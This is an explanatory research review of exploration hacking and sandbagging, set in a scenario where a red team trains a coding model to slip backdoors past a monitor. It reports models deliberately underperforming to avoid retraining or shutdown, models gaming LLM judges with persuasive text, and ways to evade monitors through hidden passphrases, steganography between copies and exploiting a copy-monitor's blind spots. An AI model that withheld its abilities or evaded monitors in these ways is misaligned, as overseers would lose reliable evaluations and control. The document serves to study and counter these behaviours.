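In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how a model's true quality changes as it scores higher with a judge. Human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" judge in place of people and trained smaller judges to imitate its preferences. They then optimised language models against a small judge and used the gold judge to check whether the answers were improving.

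The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one that the small judge likes best, the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

Here *R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, calculated as the square root of the relative entropy between them. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the small judge. The improvement is greatest when *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger judges gave better results, and the same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning.

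A judge would improve only slowly with more human verdicts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons the judge learned from. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would then raise the possible improvement by only about 41%. Their proof uses a simplified model of quality, but the rule fitted their experiments well. A red team that wanted a judge to stand in for careful human readers could therefore spend a lot on reviewers and gain little.

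An obvious precaution is to check the results with a second judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this works in some cases and fails badly in others. It used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the training judges gave a score without reasoning first, the second judge exposed the problem, because the trained models eventually got nearly perfect marks from the training judges but poor marks from the gold judge.

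When the training judges did reason first, the gold judge also gave high marks. But the researchers read the outputs of one trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to write text that persuaded judges to approve its answers, instead of doing the tasks. This also worked on GPT-4.1, another judge, which compared answers in a different way. On a set of creative-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Warning the gold judge about the trick in its instructions did not help. Models trained from two other starting points did less well on those creative-writing tasks, so such training is not certain to produce this result.

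A high score against one judge may not carry over to another, and when it does, it may be only because the judges share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. A panel of similar monitors could agree that an attack looks innocent when a person would see at once that something was wrong.

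### What a score against one monitor can answer

In most of this research, a model that fools its judge has failed. For a red team, whether fooling the judge counts as failure depends on what the judge is for. If the judge stands in for careful human readers, an output that exploits one of its quirks doesn't show whether those readers would be fooled. But if the judge is the monitor the company actually uses, a backdoor that exploits its quirks is a success, because it would also get past the monitor in deployment.

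An automatic check can determine exactly whether a particular monitor flagged a program, but not whether anyone would notice the attack. The monitor's result is much of what the company needs to know. Clymer limits his account of elicitation to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and the company can treat its monitor as part of those surroundings. If backdoors get past the monitor 90% of the time, the earlier estimate of 73% for the attack that needs three unnoticed actions holds, regardless of whether a different reader would notice them.

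The score is meaningful only if the company holds the monitor's alarm rate at a set level, since a monitor that flags every program would catch every backdoor and be useless. The company also needs a separate check that the backdoors work, or the attack policy could score well by writing harmless code. If engineers also read the code, the score may overstate the real risk, because they could catch backdoors that the monitor misses.

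Testing the attacks against a second monitor that wasn't used in training can show how much of the result is specific to the first. Suppose the backdoors get past the second monitor only 55% of the time, so the three-action attack would get past it about 17% of the time. The company should still plan for 73% while it uses the first monitor. It can't assume that switching to the second would lower the risk to 17%, because the attack policy has never trained against that monitor. It would have to run the elicitation again with the second monitor.

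## Could a model keep its best strategies out of the training run?

A check can only score the attempts that a model makes. If the software company's coding model could get past the monitor with some method but never tries it during training, reinforcement learning can't strengthen that method, and the red team's score levels off below what the model could do. So far, attempts have been missing by chance, but a model might also leave them out on purpose.

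In exploration hacking, a model deliberately changes which attempts it makes during reinforcement learning to influence what it learns. This is a bigger problem for evaluators than sandbagging on an ordinary test, which lowers one score. Training the model on the dangerous task is supposed to counter sandbagging, but here the model underperforms during that training.

### From a warning to a definition

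Safety researchers were describing the problem by 2023, comparing evaluation methods by what an evaluator has to assume about a model that may be working against the test. With prompting alone, the evaluator has to assume that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone, since nothing corrects it for a deliberately wrong answer. With fine-tuning on good examples, the evaluator only has to assume that the model isn't gradient hacking. Reinforcement learning requires an assumption between these two in strength. It will gradually reduce deliberate failure if the model sometimes succeeds, so the evaluator has to assume that the model doesn't prevent every success.

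Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) describes exploration hacking as a model intentionally making some very good actions so unlikely that training never samples them. The online post *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* later defined it formally, and then so did the 2026 paper *Exploration Hacking*, in which Jang, Falck, Braun and colleagues tested the idea.

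The definition starts from a target, the set of trained models that the developer hopes to end up with. For the software company, this might be every version of its coding model that gets at least 90% of its backdoors past the monitor. For each task *x*, let *T*(*x*) be the attempts that at least one of these target models would make with a probability of at least *α*. A model outside the target set is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

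1. Under-sampling. On a non-negligible share of the training tasks, the model has an extremely low probability of making any attempt in *T*(*x*), so training gets almost no signal towards the target.
2. Latent capability. The model is able to make such attempts. Either it makes them readily when given a similar prompt, or another model with almost the same parameters does.

The threshold *α* suits short answers better than long programs, because a model rarely writes exactly the same program twice. Jang and colleagues offer the two signs of latent capability only as rules of thumb. The signs are also hard to use, because an evaluator who had found the right prompt would no longer need the training to bring out the skill.

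Neither condition includes a motive, although the informal definition does. A password-locked model that never succeeds without its password would meet both conditions, though nobody thinks it is plotting anything. Leaving out motive is convenient for an evaluator, who can't easily observe motives and gets the same misleading score whether or not the model has one.

A model could hold back completely or partly. If it avoids every good attempt, its score stays flat and the training appears to have failed. It could instead let its score rise but keep it below the level that would cause alarm. For example, the company's model might learn to plant crude backdoors that go unnoticed 30% of the time, but never try its subtle ones during training. This would be harder to spot, because the training appears to have worked and scores can also plateau by accident. A model could also earn the full reward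 while favouring attempts that reinforce its own preferences. That could be dangerous in other ways, but it need not lower the measured skill.

According to the paper, a model can do any of this deliberately only if it recognises that it is in reinforcement learning, is inclined to reason strategically about that, works out a plan that would succeed, acts on the plan, and keeps acting on it while training pushes the other way.

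### When holding back is easy

In their essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris and Stastny say that exploration hacking is easy when the model already knows which action would earn a high reward, and the action is very different from anything the model would do by accident.

A secret passphrase meets both conditions. Suppose the company's monitor is also an AI model, and the coding model has learned a phrase that would stop the monitor from raising an alarm. The red team trains the coding model to get past the monitor, hoping the phrase will come out, but the model never writes it. Training is unlikely to produce the phrase by chance, because even five words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 form one of 10²⁰ possible phrases. Any useful passphrase would be hard to find this way, since a phrase that turned up in ordinary text would not work as a signal.

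Shlegeris and Stastny's other example is an undisclosed software flaw. A model might have found a flaw in Linux while training on its source code, and be saving it for later. If an evaluator rewards the model for breaking into a Linux machine, the model can avoid using the flaw, which is the only method it is sure of, and they expect the training to achieve effectively nothing. If the machine has other weaknesses, training might still find those. The score would then rise, giving the evaluator even less reason to suspect that the model was holding something back.

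To keep a strategy out of the training run, a model must withhold it very reliably. For an even chance of getting through 64,000 attempts without a slip, it could slip only about once in 92,000. This may be easier than it sounds, because the model makes the same simple decision every time, to leave out one strategy it can clearly identify.

Shlegeris and Stastny also consider a model that plays the attacker in a sabotage test. Some sabotage requires a plan with many steps, which the model must follow consistently across separate conversations without passing information between them. A model that has thought of such a plan can spoil the test by not following it. The model would seem unable to coordinate, and nobody would see a suspicious failed attack.

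### When the model does not know what works

Avoiding the best action is much harder for a model that can't identify it. If any of ten approaches might get past the monitor and the model can't predict which will, its ordinary attempts will sometimes include one that works, and the reward will reinforce it.

The model could pick one of the ten approaches arbitrarily and repeat it. If exactly one works, it has a 90% chance of picking one that fails, and training would not test the other nine, so the model would learn nothing about them either. Shlegeris and Stastny point out that this helps only a model that wants to avoid acquiring a skill, since it protects no knowledge the model already has. The company would then underestimate what outsiders could achieve by training the model properly, but its estimate of what the model could do unaided would be less affected.

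Holding back is also hard when good and bad attempts resemble each other. Randomness in the model's choices may turn a mediocre attempt into a good one. Training on the mediocre attempt can also make the good one more likely, because both depend on some of the same parameters. To keep good attempts out of training, the model would have to avoid the mediocre ones too.

For these reasons, Shlegeris and Stastny are pessimistic about getting a model to reveal a secret signal, but much less worried about models that refuse to learn.

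A model would probably find it hard to keep most of its skill at planting backdoors out of the training run. It usually can't be certain in advance that a particular monitor will miss a particular flaw, so it has to find out by trying. Backdoors also range from clumsy to subtle, so training can improve them gradually. The exceptions are flaws that the model has good reason to expect the monitor to miss. For example, if the monitor is a copy of the model, the model may be able to predict fairly well what its copy will overlook.

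Steganography depends more on what the model and its receiver already share. If two copies of a model already know a way to exchange hidden messages, that method is like the passphrase, but it is even harder to discover by accident because both copies have to use it at once. If the sender tries the method in one attempt out of 1,000 and the receiver independently looks for it equally rarely, a message gets through once in a million attempts. But if the copies have no method yet, they need the rewards to develop one, and they have no finished strategy to withhold. A red team could therefore accurately measure how well a model learns to hide messages and still miss a method the model had from the start.

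### Models trained to resist

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could withstand reinforcement learning at all. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on certain tasks. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward these "locked" models for good performance and see whether the skill came back. As a control, they used an unlocked model, or the same model in another context, to show that the reinforcement learning worked.

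Researchers compared a model that was only prompted to underperform with one they had trained to do so, using KernelBench, a set of problems in writing fast code for graphics processors. The prompted model returned to normal performance within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the trained model stayed well below that level for more than 500. Adding examples of underperformance to the prompt made the prompted model more resistant, but never as resistant as the trained one. According to the researchers, the prompted model followed its instructions too inconsistently, and reinforcement learning soon weakened the prompt's effect.

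They ran a similar test with four-option questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. Reinforcement learning raised one locked variant from that level to more than 50%, but another did not improve. The difference came mainly from how predictably each variant behaved, since GRPO learns little from a group of similar attempts. The more predictable variant resisted reinforcement learning better even in a version that followed its training only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the other variant.

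Braun, Jang and colleagues also tested larger groups in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* (2025). Increasing the number of attempts per question from four to eight sped up learning, but the predictable variant stayed near 25% in most runs. Its resistance broke down in only one run, after about 500 steps. Eight is still a small group, so a developer with much more computing power might have broken the resistance sooner.

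A model that always fails at biology or programming would soon attract attention, so Jang and colleagues also built models that deliberately underperformed only when a cue suggested a safety evaluation. On BigCodeBench, a set of general programming tasks, one such model passed about 20% of the tests with the cue and about 65% without it, the same as the original model.

The model resisted reinforcement learning better when the researchers had trained it longer to hold back. After 180 steps of that training, its score with the cue stayed flat during reinforcement learning, but after 40 steps it rose to two or three times the starting level. Both versions programmed normally throughout when the cue was absent.

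The last test resembled OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, with biology questions and a simulated web search tool. Most of the reward was for correct answers, with a little for using the tool. The locked model improved without the cue, but when the cue was present, it used the tool more and its accuracy fell. It could have been collecting the smaller reward while giving up the larger one, although the researchers didn't establish this. An evaluator who looked only at how much the model searched might have thought the training was going well.

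On the programming tasks, locking the model left its general knowledge intact but made it worse at mathematics. The locked model's answers were also more varied than the original's, so a red team can't rule out exploration hacking by checking that the attempts differ, because they can vary in wording while all avoiding the same strategy.

The researchers found it harder to build resistant models for programming than for multiple-choice questions. Each programming problem came with several tests, so some attempts passed more tests than others, and training could build on these small differences. By the same reasoning, a monitor that rates how suspicious a program looks should make resistance harder than one that either flags the program or doesn't.

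### Detecting and reversing the resistance

The locked models were fairly easy to detect. Their reasoning openly mentioned underperforming, and a monitor that read it could identify them reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini could also reliably distinguish them, from the final answers alone, from smaller Qwen models that scored badly because they were less able. It did slightly worse with vague instructions than with a list of signs to look for.

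Jang and colleagues also added small random changes, or noise, to the parameters they had trained. Noise normally makes a model worse, and it did when the cue was absent. When the cue was present, a moderate amount of noise improved the score, apparently because it disrupted the lock before it damaged the underlying skill, but larger amounts ruined both the lock and the skill.

Fine-tuning on good examples quickly reversed the resistance. On the biology questions with the search tool, the locked model's accuracy with the cue present rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps. The training set contained 2,560 examples of good tool use, half of them with the cue. At 80%, the model had been holding back less than the variant that stayed at 25%. On a separate set of virology questions, the model recovered within 60 steps.

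The programming result may be more useful for a red team, because the examples came from a weaker model. The researchers took attempts by a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and kept the ones that scored well. Fine-tuning on these attempts worked where reinforcement learning had failed. The lightly locked model recovered in about 80 steps, and the thoroughly locked one in about 100. But the weaker model could already solve many of these problems, and *Exploration Hacking* describes the test only as a sense check, since full examples may not exist for the skills that matter.

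These results are encouraging, but the researchers claim them only for models built this way. These models were trained narrowly, and to reason openly about holding back, so it isn't surprising that noise, monitors and examples all worked. The researchers tested one family of models and one training method. They suspect GRPO may be easier to resist than methods that estimate the expected reward separately, because GRPO compares each attempt only with others in its group, but they didn't test this.

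### How holding back can survive mistakes

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the models that resisted best rarely did anything that training could reinforce. A later project found that models can keep underperforming even after making many mistakes and losing reward for them. To explain this, Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) divide the process by which reinforcement learning removes a bad behaviour into five stages. Each stage depends on the one before, so the behaviour can survive if any stage fails.

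| Stage | What has to happen | How it might fail with backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training includes tasks on which the model would hold back | Nearly all the tasks are ordinary programming |
| Failed execution | The model sometimes fails to hold back | Leaving out one known flaw is so easy that it never slips |
| Reward change | The slip changes the reward | The check scores a subtle backdoor no higher than a crude one |
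| Policy update | The training method turns this difference into a change in the model | A limit on how far each step can move the model absorbs most of the effect |
| Generalisation | The change affects other tasks too | The model stops holding back only on the problem where it slipped |

The passphrase is a failure of the second stage, and much of the earlier discussion of unreliable checks concerns the third. A lot can go wrong at these stages without any effort by the model. Brown and colleagues count any undesired behaviour that persists in this way, whether or not the model knows it is in training. They also warn that punishing clumsy attempts to hold back may make a model better at it, so a red team that sees fewer slips can't assume the behaviour is going away.

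The five stages come from experiments on AI debate, a training method in which two models argue about a question and a judge decides who won. In a simplified version, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a model to check the statements of another model that lied half the time. They had first trained the checker, Llama-3.1-8B, to accept whatever the other model said about health. They used only questions that the checker could answer by itself.

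They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, using judges of different strengths. A judge of strength *c* withheld the reward with probability *c* when the model accepted a lie about health. Exposing such a lie always earned 1, and accepting it earned 1 − *c* on average, so the advantage of doing the right thing was

1 − (1 − *c*) = *c*

With a perfect judge, the advantage was 1. With the weakest, it was only 0.1, although exposing the lie was still the better choice.

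At the start, the locked model caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. After 6,380 steps with a perfect judge, it caught about 74% and was still improving, while a model without the lock had levelled off much earlier, near 90%. These later figures come from only about 54 questions. The locked model lagged further behind when the judge was weaker. Real AI judges gave slightly worse results than artificial judges that caught the same share of lies, perhaps because a real judge keeps missing the same lies.

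A weaker judge in this experiment both offered a smaller advantage and made the rewards more random, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that resistance can disappear slowly even when the check is perfect, so a red team that stops training early might mistake a slow recovery for the model's limit.

The other experiment used full debates between two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers first trained the model to answer every kind of question incorrectly. During reinforcement learning, they instructed it to keep doing badly on health questions and to answer all others normally. Training ran for 256 steps of 128 debates each, and about 14% of the debates, or roughly 4,600, were on health questions.

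Accuracy recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health, particularly when the debates had more rounds. In the transcripts, the debaters often gave away why they were choosing wrong answers, and the judges penalised them for it. This suggests that the model had not found an effective way to resist, despite the slow recovery. The researchers also considered whether the two debaters were protecting each other, but the debaters agreed less often on health than on other subjects.

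The explanation that fitted best was a failure of generalisation. Once the model was trying to do badly on one subject, what it learned from other subjects stopped carrying over. When half of the training questions were about health, accuracy on health recovered at the same rate as accuracy on other subjects, despite the instruction to do badly on health. With no health questions in training, accuracy on health barely moved. After the researchers removed the instruction, training on other subjects improved the health answers almost as much as training on health itself.

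They call this generalisation splitting. They tentatively suggest that the model begins a health question by thinking about how to underperform, which leads its reasoning away from anything it practised on other subjects. Asking the model to write a haiku before each health answer didn't have the same effect, so a different routine alone doesn't seem to be enough. They say they don't fully understand the phenomenon and that another explanation may be better.

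All of the KernelBench training was on the task where the model was holding back, compared with only a seventh of the debate training. This difference may explain why the debate result seems to conflict with the KernelBench test, in which a model instructed to underperform recovered within 100 steps. Taylor and colleagues had seen a similar lack of transfer with Oak, the model that held back only on cybersecurity. A red team that trains a model on many programming tasks and only a few backdoor tasks may therefore get a low score for backdoors even if the model is bad at hiding its ability.

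### Would a scheming model bother?

Most of this discussion assumes that a model would sandbag if it had something to gain. One can reasonably argue that a scheming model might not, even if it could preserve its goals through training, would benefit from sandbagging, and faced no countermeasures.

Training gives a model habits as well as the ability to plan, and a habit may sometimes override a plan. During training, this tends to happen where it earns reward. Deliberate underperformance differs from what training rewarded, so it is uncertain whether a plan to underperform would override the habit of doing well. In the most similar situations the model has experienced, doing badly earned a low reward, so a model that has solved millions of programming problems as well as it could might do well on the next one too, whatever it had concluded about its long-term interests.

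This argument is less convincing for hard tasks, which depend more on general reasoning and less on habit. These tasks usually worry evaluators most. According to one reply, the argument may at least give evaluators a good idea of simpler abilities, such as which facts about biology a model knows. Another reply is that a model that detected its habits working against its goals would remove them if it could.

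A model's habit of performing well may also be weaker for covert attacks than for programming in general. Developers train models to write good code and to refuse requests for harmful code, so a model asked for a backdoor may have one habit that favours a good answer and another that favours a poor answer or a refusal. Helpful-only training would weaken the second habit without necessarily strengthening the first. This argument about habit gives an evaluator some reason to doubt that a model would sandbag automatically, but it can't replace a test.

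### What today's models do

The frontier models that researchers have audited can reason about exploration hacking, but they seldom act on it without help. Jang and colleagues told a range of models that they were being trained with reinforcement learning and that showing dangerous ability would lead to retraining or shutdown. The prompts ranged from giving almost no further help to giving a complete plan for underperforming. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasons behind the responses.

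With little help, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave a wrong answer because they thought the information was dangerous. With a complete plan, some models' accuracy fell far below its usual level, by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most dishonest answers still seemed to be ordinary sandbagging, in which the model hid what it knew but did not mention avoiding a training update.

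A more realistic version left the information in files that the models could find while working. The researchers tested 12 models on virology questions, with 20 trials per model at each level of help.

| Information in the files | Share of trials classified as exploration hacking |
|---|---|
| Full | 23.3% |
| Partial | 18.8% |
| Minimal | 17.9% |

These rates were somewhat higher than when the prompt contained the same information. The top and bottom rows differ by only 13 trials out of 240, so chance could explain the difference. Some models did this far more than others, and many reasoned about the training without underperforming on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* concludes in its plain-language summary that today's most capable models don't pursue this behaviour on their own. That fits the tests with little help in the prompt, but it fits the file experiment less well. More than one trial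 in six there counted as exploration hacking even with minimal information, although the researchers had planted files for the models to find.

Other studies also found that the behaviour depends on the situation. Braun and colleagues gave an earlier generation of models a fictional military scenario in which they could find out that they were being trained for a purpose that conflicted with their values, and that doing badly might delay their deployment. About 10% of trials contained such reasoning. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models not trained in deception can underperform strategically when the prompt stresses the consequences of an evaluation. The researchers deliberately amplified this effect, so their result shows that a prompt can elicit the behaviour, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary test.

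For the software company, this evidence makes deliberate exploration hacking an unlikely explanation for a low score from models like the ones audited. It is weaker evidence about newer models, because developers have released much more capable ones since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. The audits also looked only at what models wrote in individual trials. The researchers didn't train the frontier models, so they couldn't see whether any of them would keep holding back for hundreds of training steps, as the locked Qwen models did.

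## What can bring withheld strategies to light?

If a model never tries a strategy during training, someone else can supply it, or something can make the model use it by mistake. Ryan Greenblatt (in his 2025 notes) and Shlegeris and Stastny (in their essay), all writing for Redwood Research, propose several ways to do this. Some need human examples, which are scarce for covert attacks, while others need only a way to score the model's attempts.

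### Help from people

Even imperfect examples can give reinforcement learning a better start. The software company's red team would fine-tune the coding model on whatever backdoors the team has written, then reward the model for getting past the monitor. Greenblatt reasons that the model then has to explore strategies at least as good as the human ones. Suppose the model gets 1% of its backdoors past the monitor, and the team's examples get through 40% of the time. If the model learns to match them, a group of 64 attempts will average about 26 successes instead of fewer than one.

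If the fine-tuning makes the model hold back less in general, and not only on tasks that resemble the examples, it could also bring out strategies that nobody demonstrated.

Editing the model's attempts takes less work than writing whole examples. People might replace a weak step in its reasoning, show it a better way to divide up a long task, or grade each part of the task separately. Reading a chain of the model's reasoning and rewriting 300 words might take two hours, compared with the earlier figure of 40 hours for writing a whole chain. The editor still has to recognise the weak step and know a better one. Greenblatt says it is unclear how good human examples must be to force a model to explore, and he warns that edits may not work on future models that reason in internal states people can't read.

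People can also suggest a strategy that they couldn't carry out themselves. In the earlier example, a red team faced 50 plausible approaches and had time to write examples of only five. It could instead describe each of the 50 in a sentence and collect 64 attempts at each, for a total of 3,200. It could then train the model on the successful attempts with the descriptions removed, so that the model learns to use those approaches unprompted. This needs no demonstrations, but somebody has to think of the right approach, and a model that is withholding the approach can follow the suggestion badly.

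The company could also begin with easier tasks, using a monitor that misses a lot and bringing in stricter ones as the model improves. If one backdoor in ten gets past the weakest monitor, the model has about six successes to learn from in each group of 64, even if only one in a million would get past the strictest. Shlegeris and Stastny expect that developers may adopt this kind of training anyway to make models more capable, and that it could partly counter exploration hacking. This approach suits skills that improve by degrees, but it won't bring out a secret passphrase, which a model either writes or doesn't. A weak monitor also rewards crude backdoors, so the early stages may strengthen methods that fail against stricter ones.

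### Several models exploring together

A red team can have several different models attempt the same task, then train all of them on the best attempts overall. A model can then keep a strategy hidden only if the others avoid it too.

This helps most when the models don't know which strategy works. In the earlier case, where only one of ten approaches works, a model that picks arbitrarily has a 10% chance of choosing it. If five models choose independently, the chance that at least one picks it is 41%, and with ten models it is 65%.

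Using several models avoids the need for human examples, but the company needs models that differ from one another and are good at the task. Shlegeris and Stastny expect much less benefit when every model can tell which actions to avoid. Models from one developer may also make similar choices because they learned from similar data. If the company's newest model is far more capable than the rest, the others may never find the strategies it is withholding.

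### One slip in 100,000

Greenblatt argues that if a model slips and uses one strategy it had been withholding, training might bring out most of the others. If that strategy earns a high reward, training makes the model more likely to use it again, but may also make the model less inclined to hold back in general. The model would then start to try other withheld strategies, training would reward those too, and the process could continue until little remained hidden. To stop this, the model would have to use some good strategies while continuing to avoid others, which Greenblatt thinks might be difficult to keep up.

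If the coding model slips on average once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of a million attempts will contain about ten slips, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000.

Whether ten slips are enough depends on how much each one changes the model. The table assumes that every slip earns a reward and makes later slips more likely by a fixed proportion.

| Effect of each slip on the rate of later slips | Average number of attempts before the model stops holding back |
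|---|---|
| Doubles it | 200,000 |
| Raises it by 10% | 1.1 million |
| Raises it by 1% | 10.1 million |
| No effect | It never stops |

If each slip doubles the rate, the average wait is 100,000 attempts for the first slip, 50,000 for the second and 25,000 for the third, so the total wait approaches 200,000. If each slip raises the rate by only 1%, the model will be slipping about 11% more often at the end of the million-attempt run than at the start, and the red team will probably not notice the change.

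The cascade could be stronger with several models, because they would all have to avoid exactly the same actions. Whenever one model tried an action the others were withholding, training would push all of them away from holding back, and they would have to settle on a new set of actions to avoid without being able to discuss it.

In the experiments on password-locked models, which Greenblatt helped to run, good demonstrations usually removed the lock, even on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But reinforcement learning was reasonably rather than extremely sample-efficient, which he counts as some evidence against a rapid cascade.

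Greenblatt and his colleagues also looked for signs that a strong model does better after training on a few mediocre examples than on many. If a few examples make the model hold back less in general, it should briefly do better, because many examples would also teach it to copy their mediocre quality. They may have found this effect, but it was small and inconsistent. Greenblatt adds that these models probably didn't understand that they were holding back, so a model that did might respond differently.

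A cascade matters most for strategies that people could never demonstrate. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI trained to criticise another model's work. Developers can plant flaws in that work and train the critic to point them out. If the critic withholds a planted flaw because it assumes no person could have found it, the developers can correct the critic, which might also bring out criticisms that are beyond human skill. He thinks well-targeted human examples, combined with several models, might make it hard to withhold even behaviour that no human would produce.

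A model can reduce the risk of being exposed by withholding only strategies it is confident people don't know, but this is harder if it has many to hide. Suppose it withholds 50 strategies, and people have a 5% chance of demonstrating each one. If these chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that people demonstrate at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because a team that misses one unusual idea is likely to miss similar ones. A method that worked half the time would still be worth using, but the company couldn't base its estimate of risk on it.

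### Adding noise

Adding noise to a model can also make it reveal a strategy it is withholding. The noise can be added to its parameters, as in the *Exploration Hacking* experiments, or to its activations as it runs. This method requires no demonstrations, only a way to score the answers.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, raised the noise in 100 small steps and repeated this with five sets of random changes. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. For an ordinary model this ratio should be close to 1, because noise usually lowers scores. It never exceeded 1.14 when the models performed normally, but it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 when a prompt told them to do badly. A simple classifier using this ratio could identify underperforming models with 96% accuracy, even among models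 it had not seen.

Their most realistic test used Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. They asked it to do its best on mathematics problems, but a note in the files it read said that the developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two copies with added noise solved all 30. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries. Without noise, the model often explained that it was answering wrongly so that it would be deployed, but the two perfect copies never mentioned the incentive. The noise may therefore have made the model overlook the note, and that effect would not help with a model that had its own reason to hold back.

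*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a course project, reproduced the main effect on a small model prompted to do badly, though only for some sets of random changes. Results are much weaker for models trained to hold back. When Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar and Oak, the best score averaged 9% above the starting score on tests where the models held back and 4% above it on tests where they didn't. Such a small difference would make it hard to identify a sandbagging model.

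In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found that noise closed at most 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues had reported ratios of 3.1 and 5 for two password-locked models, but a ratio can be high even when the gain is small. A model that rises from 3% to 15% has a ratio of 5, but if it could score 60% with the password, it has recovered only about a fifth of the missing performance.

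In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025), Fabien Roger repeated the earlier expert-iteration experiment on a model with locked mathematical ability, this time adding noise during training as the model made its attempts. The noise never really helped. He calls the overall evidence for noise "lukewarm" and thinks it is least promising for complex behaviour that takes many words to produce. Writing a working backdoor into a large program is behaviour of this kind. More targeted changes may do better, since a commenter reported raising a locked model's mathematics score from 3% to 23% using a change found by an algorithmic search.

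Roger still thinks noise could help find secret signals between models. If noise made a model reveal its passphrase only once in 10,000 attempts, 64,000 attempts would produce it about six times. An automatic check could pick out those attempts, and training could then make them more common. No one recovered such a phrase in these experiments, so the idea justifies more research, but evaluators can't rely on it yet.

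### The auditing games

An evaluator testing a real model doesn't know whether the model is holding back. Taylor and colleagues' game recreated this uncertainty by having the red team hand over three models that weren't sandbagging along with Cedar and Oak. The red team gave some of the three odd habits to make them look suspicious. To win, the investigating team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each of the others was. It also had to present evidence that a referee found clear enough.

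For the first 160 person-hours, the investigators could prompt the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and flagging all three innocent models. For another 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. They then judged two correctly, identifying Cedar but wrongly clearing Oak. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct.

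Reading the models' answers misled the investigators. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Another model, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the team already had for comparison, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

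Prompting did no better. The investigators tried worked examples and 16 instructions, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses, but Cedar improved less than some of the innocent models did. Probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, reacted strongly to Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had added, such as double negatives, and the investigators didn't rely on them.

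In an easier trial game, the same kinds of methods caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged none of the others. The red team had put little effort into that game, and its models sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, so the final game is a better guide to a model that is good at hiding its ability. The final game's results may also be too pessimistic, because its models had learned to underperform without having to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could notice.

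Training on one correct example of the same test, the strongest remedy in the game, is also relevant to the cascade argument, because one good answer was enough to stop Cedar and Oak from holding back on the rest of that test. But the investigators trained on that example repeatedly and kept the best version, while a slip in reinforcement learning may have only one brief effect. The lack of transfer in Oak isn't direct evidence against a cascade, because Oak had no withheld answers on the other tests for training to reward.

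### Restoring an honest state

Le, Tan and Williams-King avoid retraining the model by changing its internal activity directly. They first record this activity while the model answers honestly and while it holds back. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*. When the model later holds back, they replace its position along that direction with its average position when honest:

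new activity = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

Here *h* is the current activity as a list of numbers, *h* · *v* is its position along *v*, and *t*\* is the honest position. The part of *h* that doesn't lie along *v* stays the same.

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest one was +68. Moving the model gradually from one to the other made little difference until about 61% of the way, when its accuracy jumped. This may help explain why noise has so little effect, since a random change would have to move the model a long way in one particular direction to raise its accuracy.

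The method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions in all 11 models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Le and colleagues varied the number of examples on two of the models, where two honest answers and two held-back ones were enough to recover 97%. A direction they measured on school science questions also worked on withheld knowledge of hazardous biology, so the honest answers don't have to be about the dangerous subject.

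To use this method, the evaluator needs an example of the same kind of holding back as in the model being tested, because a direction from a model prompted to do badly recovered almost nothing in a model locked by training. On programming tasks, the method worked well on three models built for code but recovered only 39% on a general one. It also failed on a harder type of lock that keeps redirecting the model's internal activity as it runs. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% on Le and colleagues' version of that lock, although Hofstätter and colleagues had found fine-tuning effective on test models of this type.

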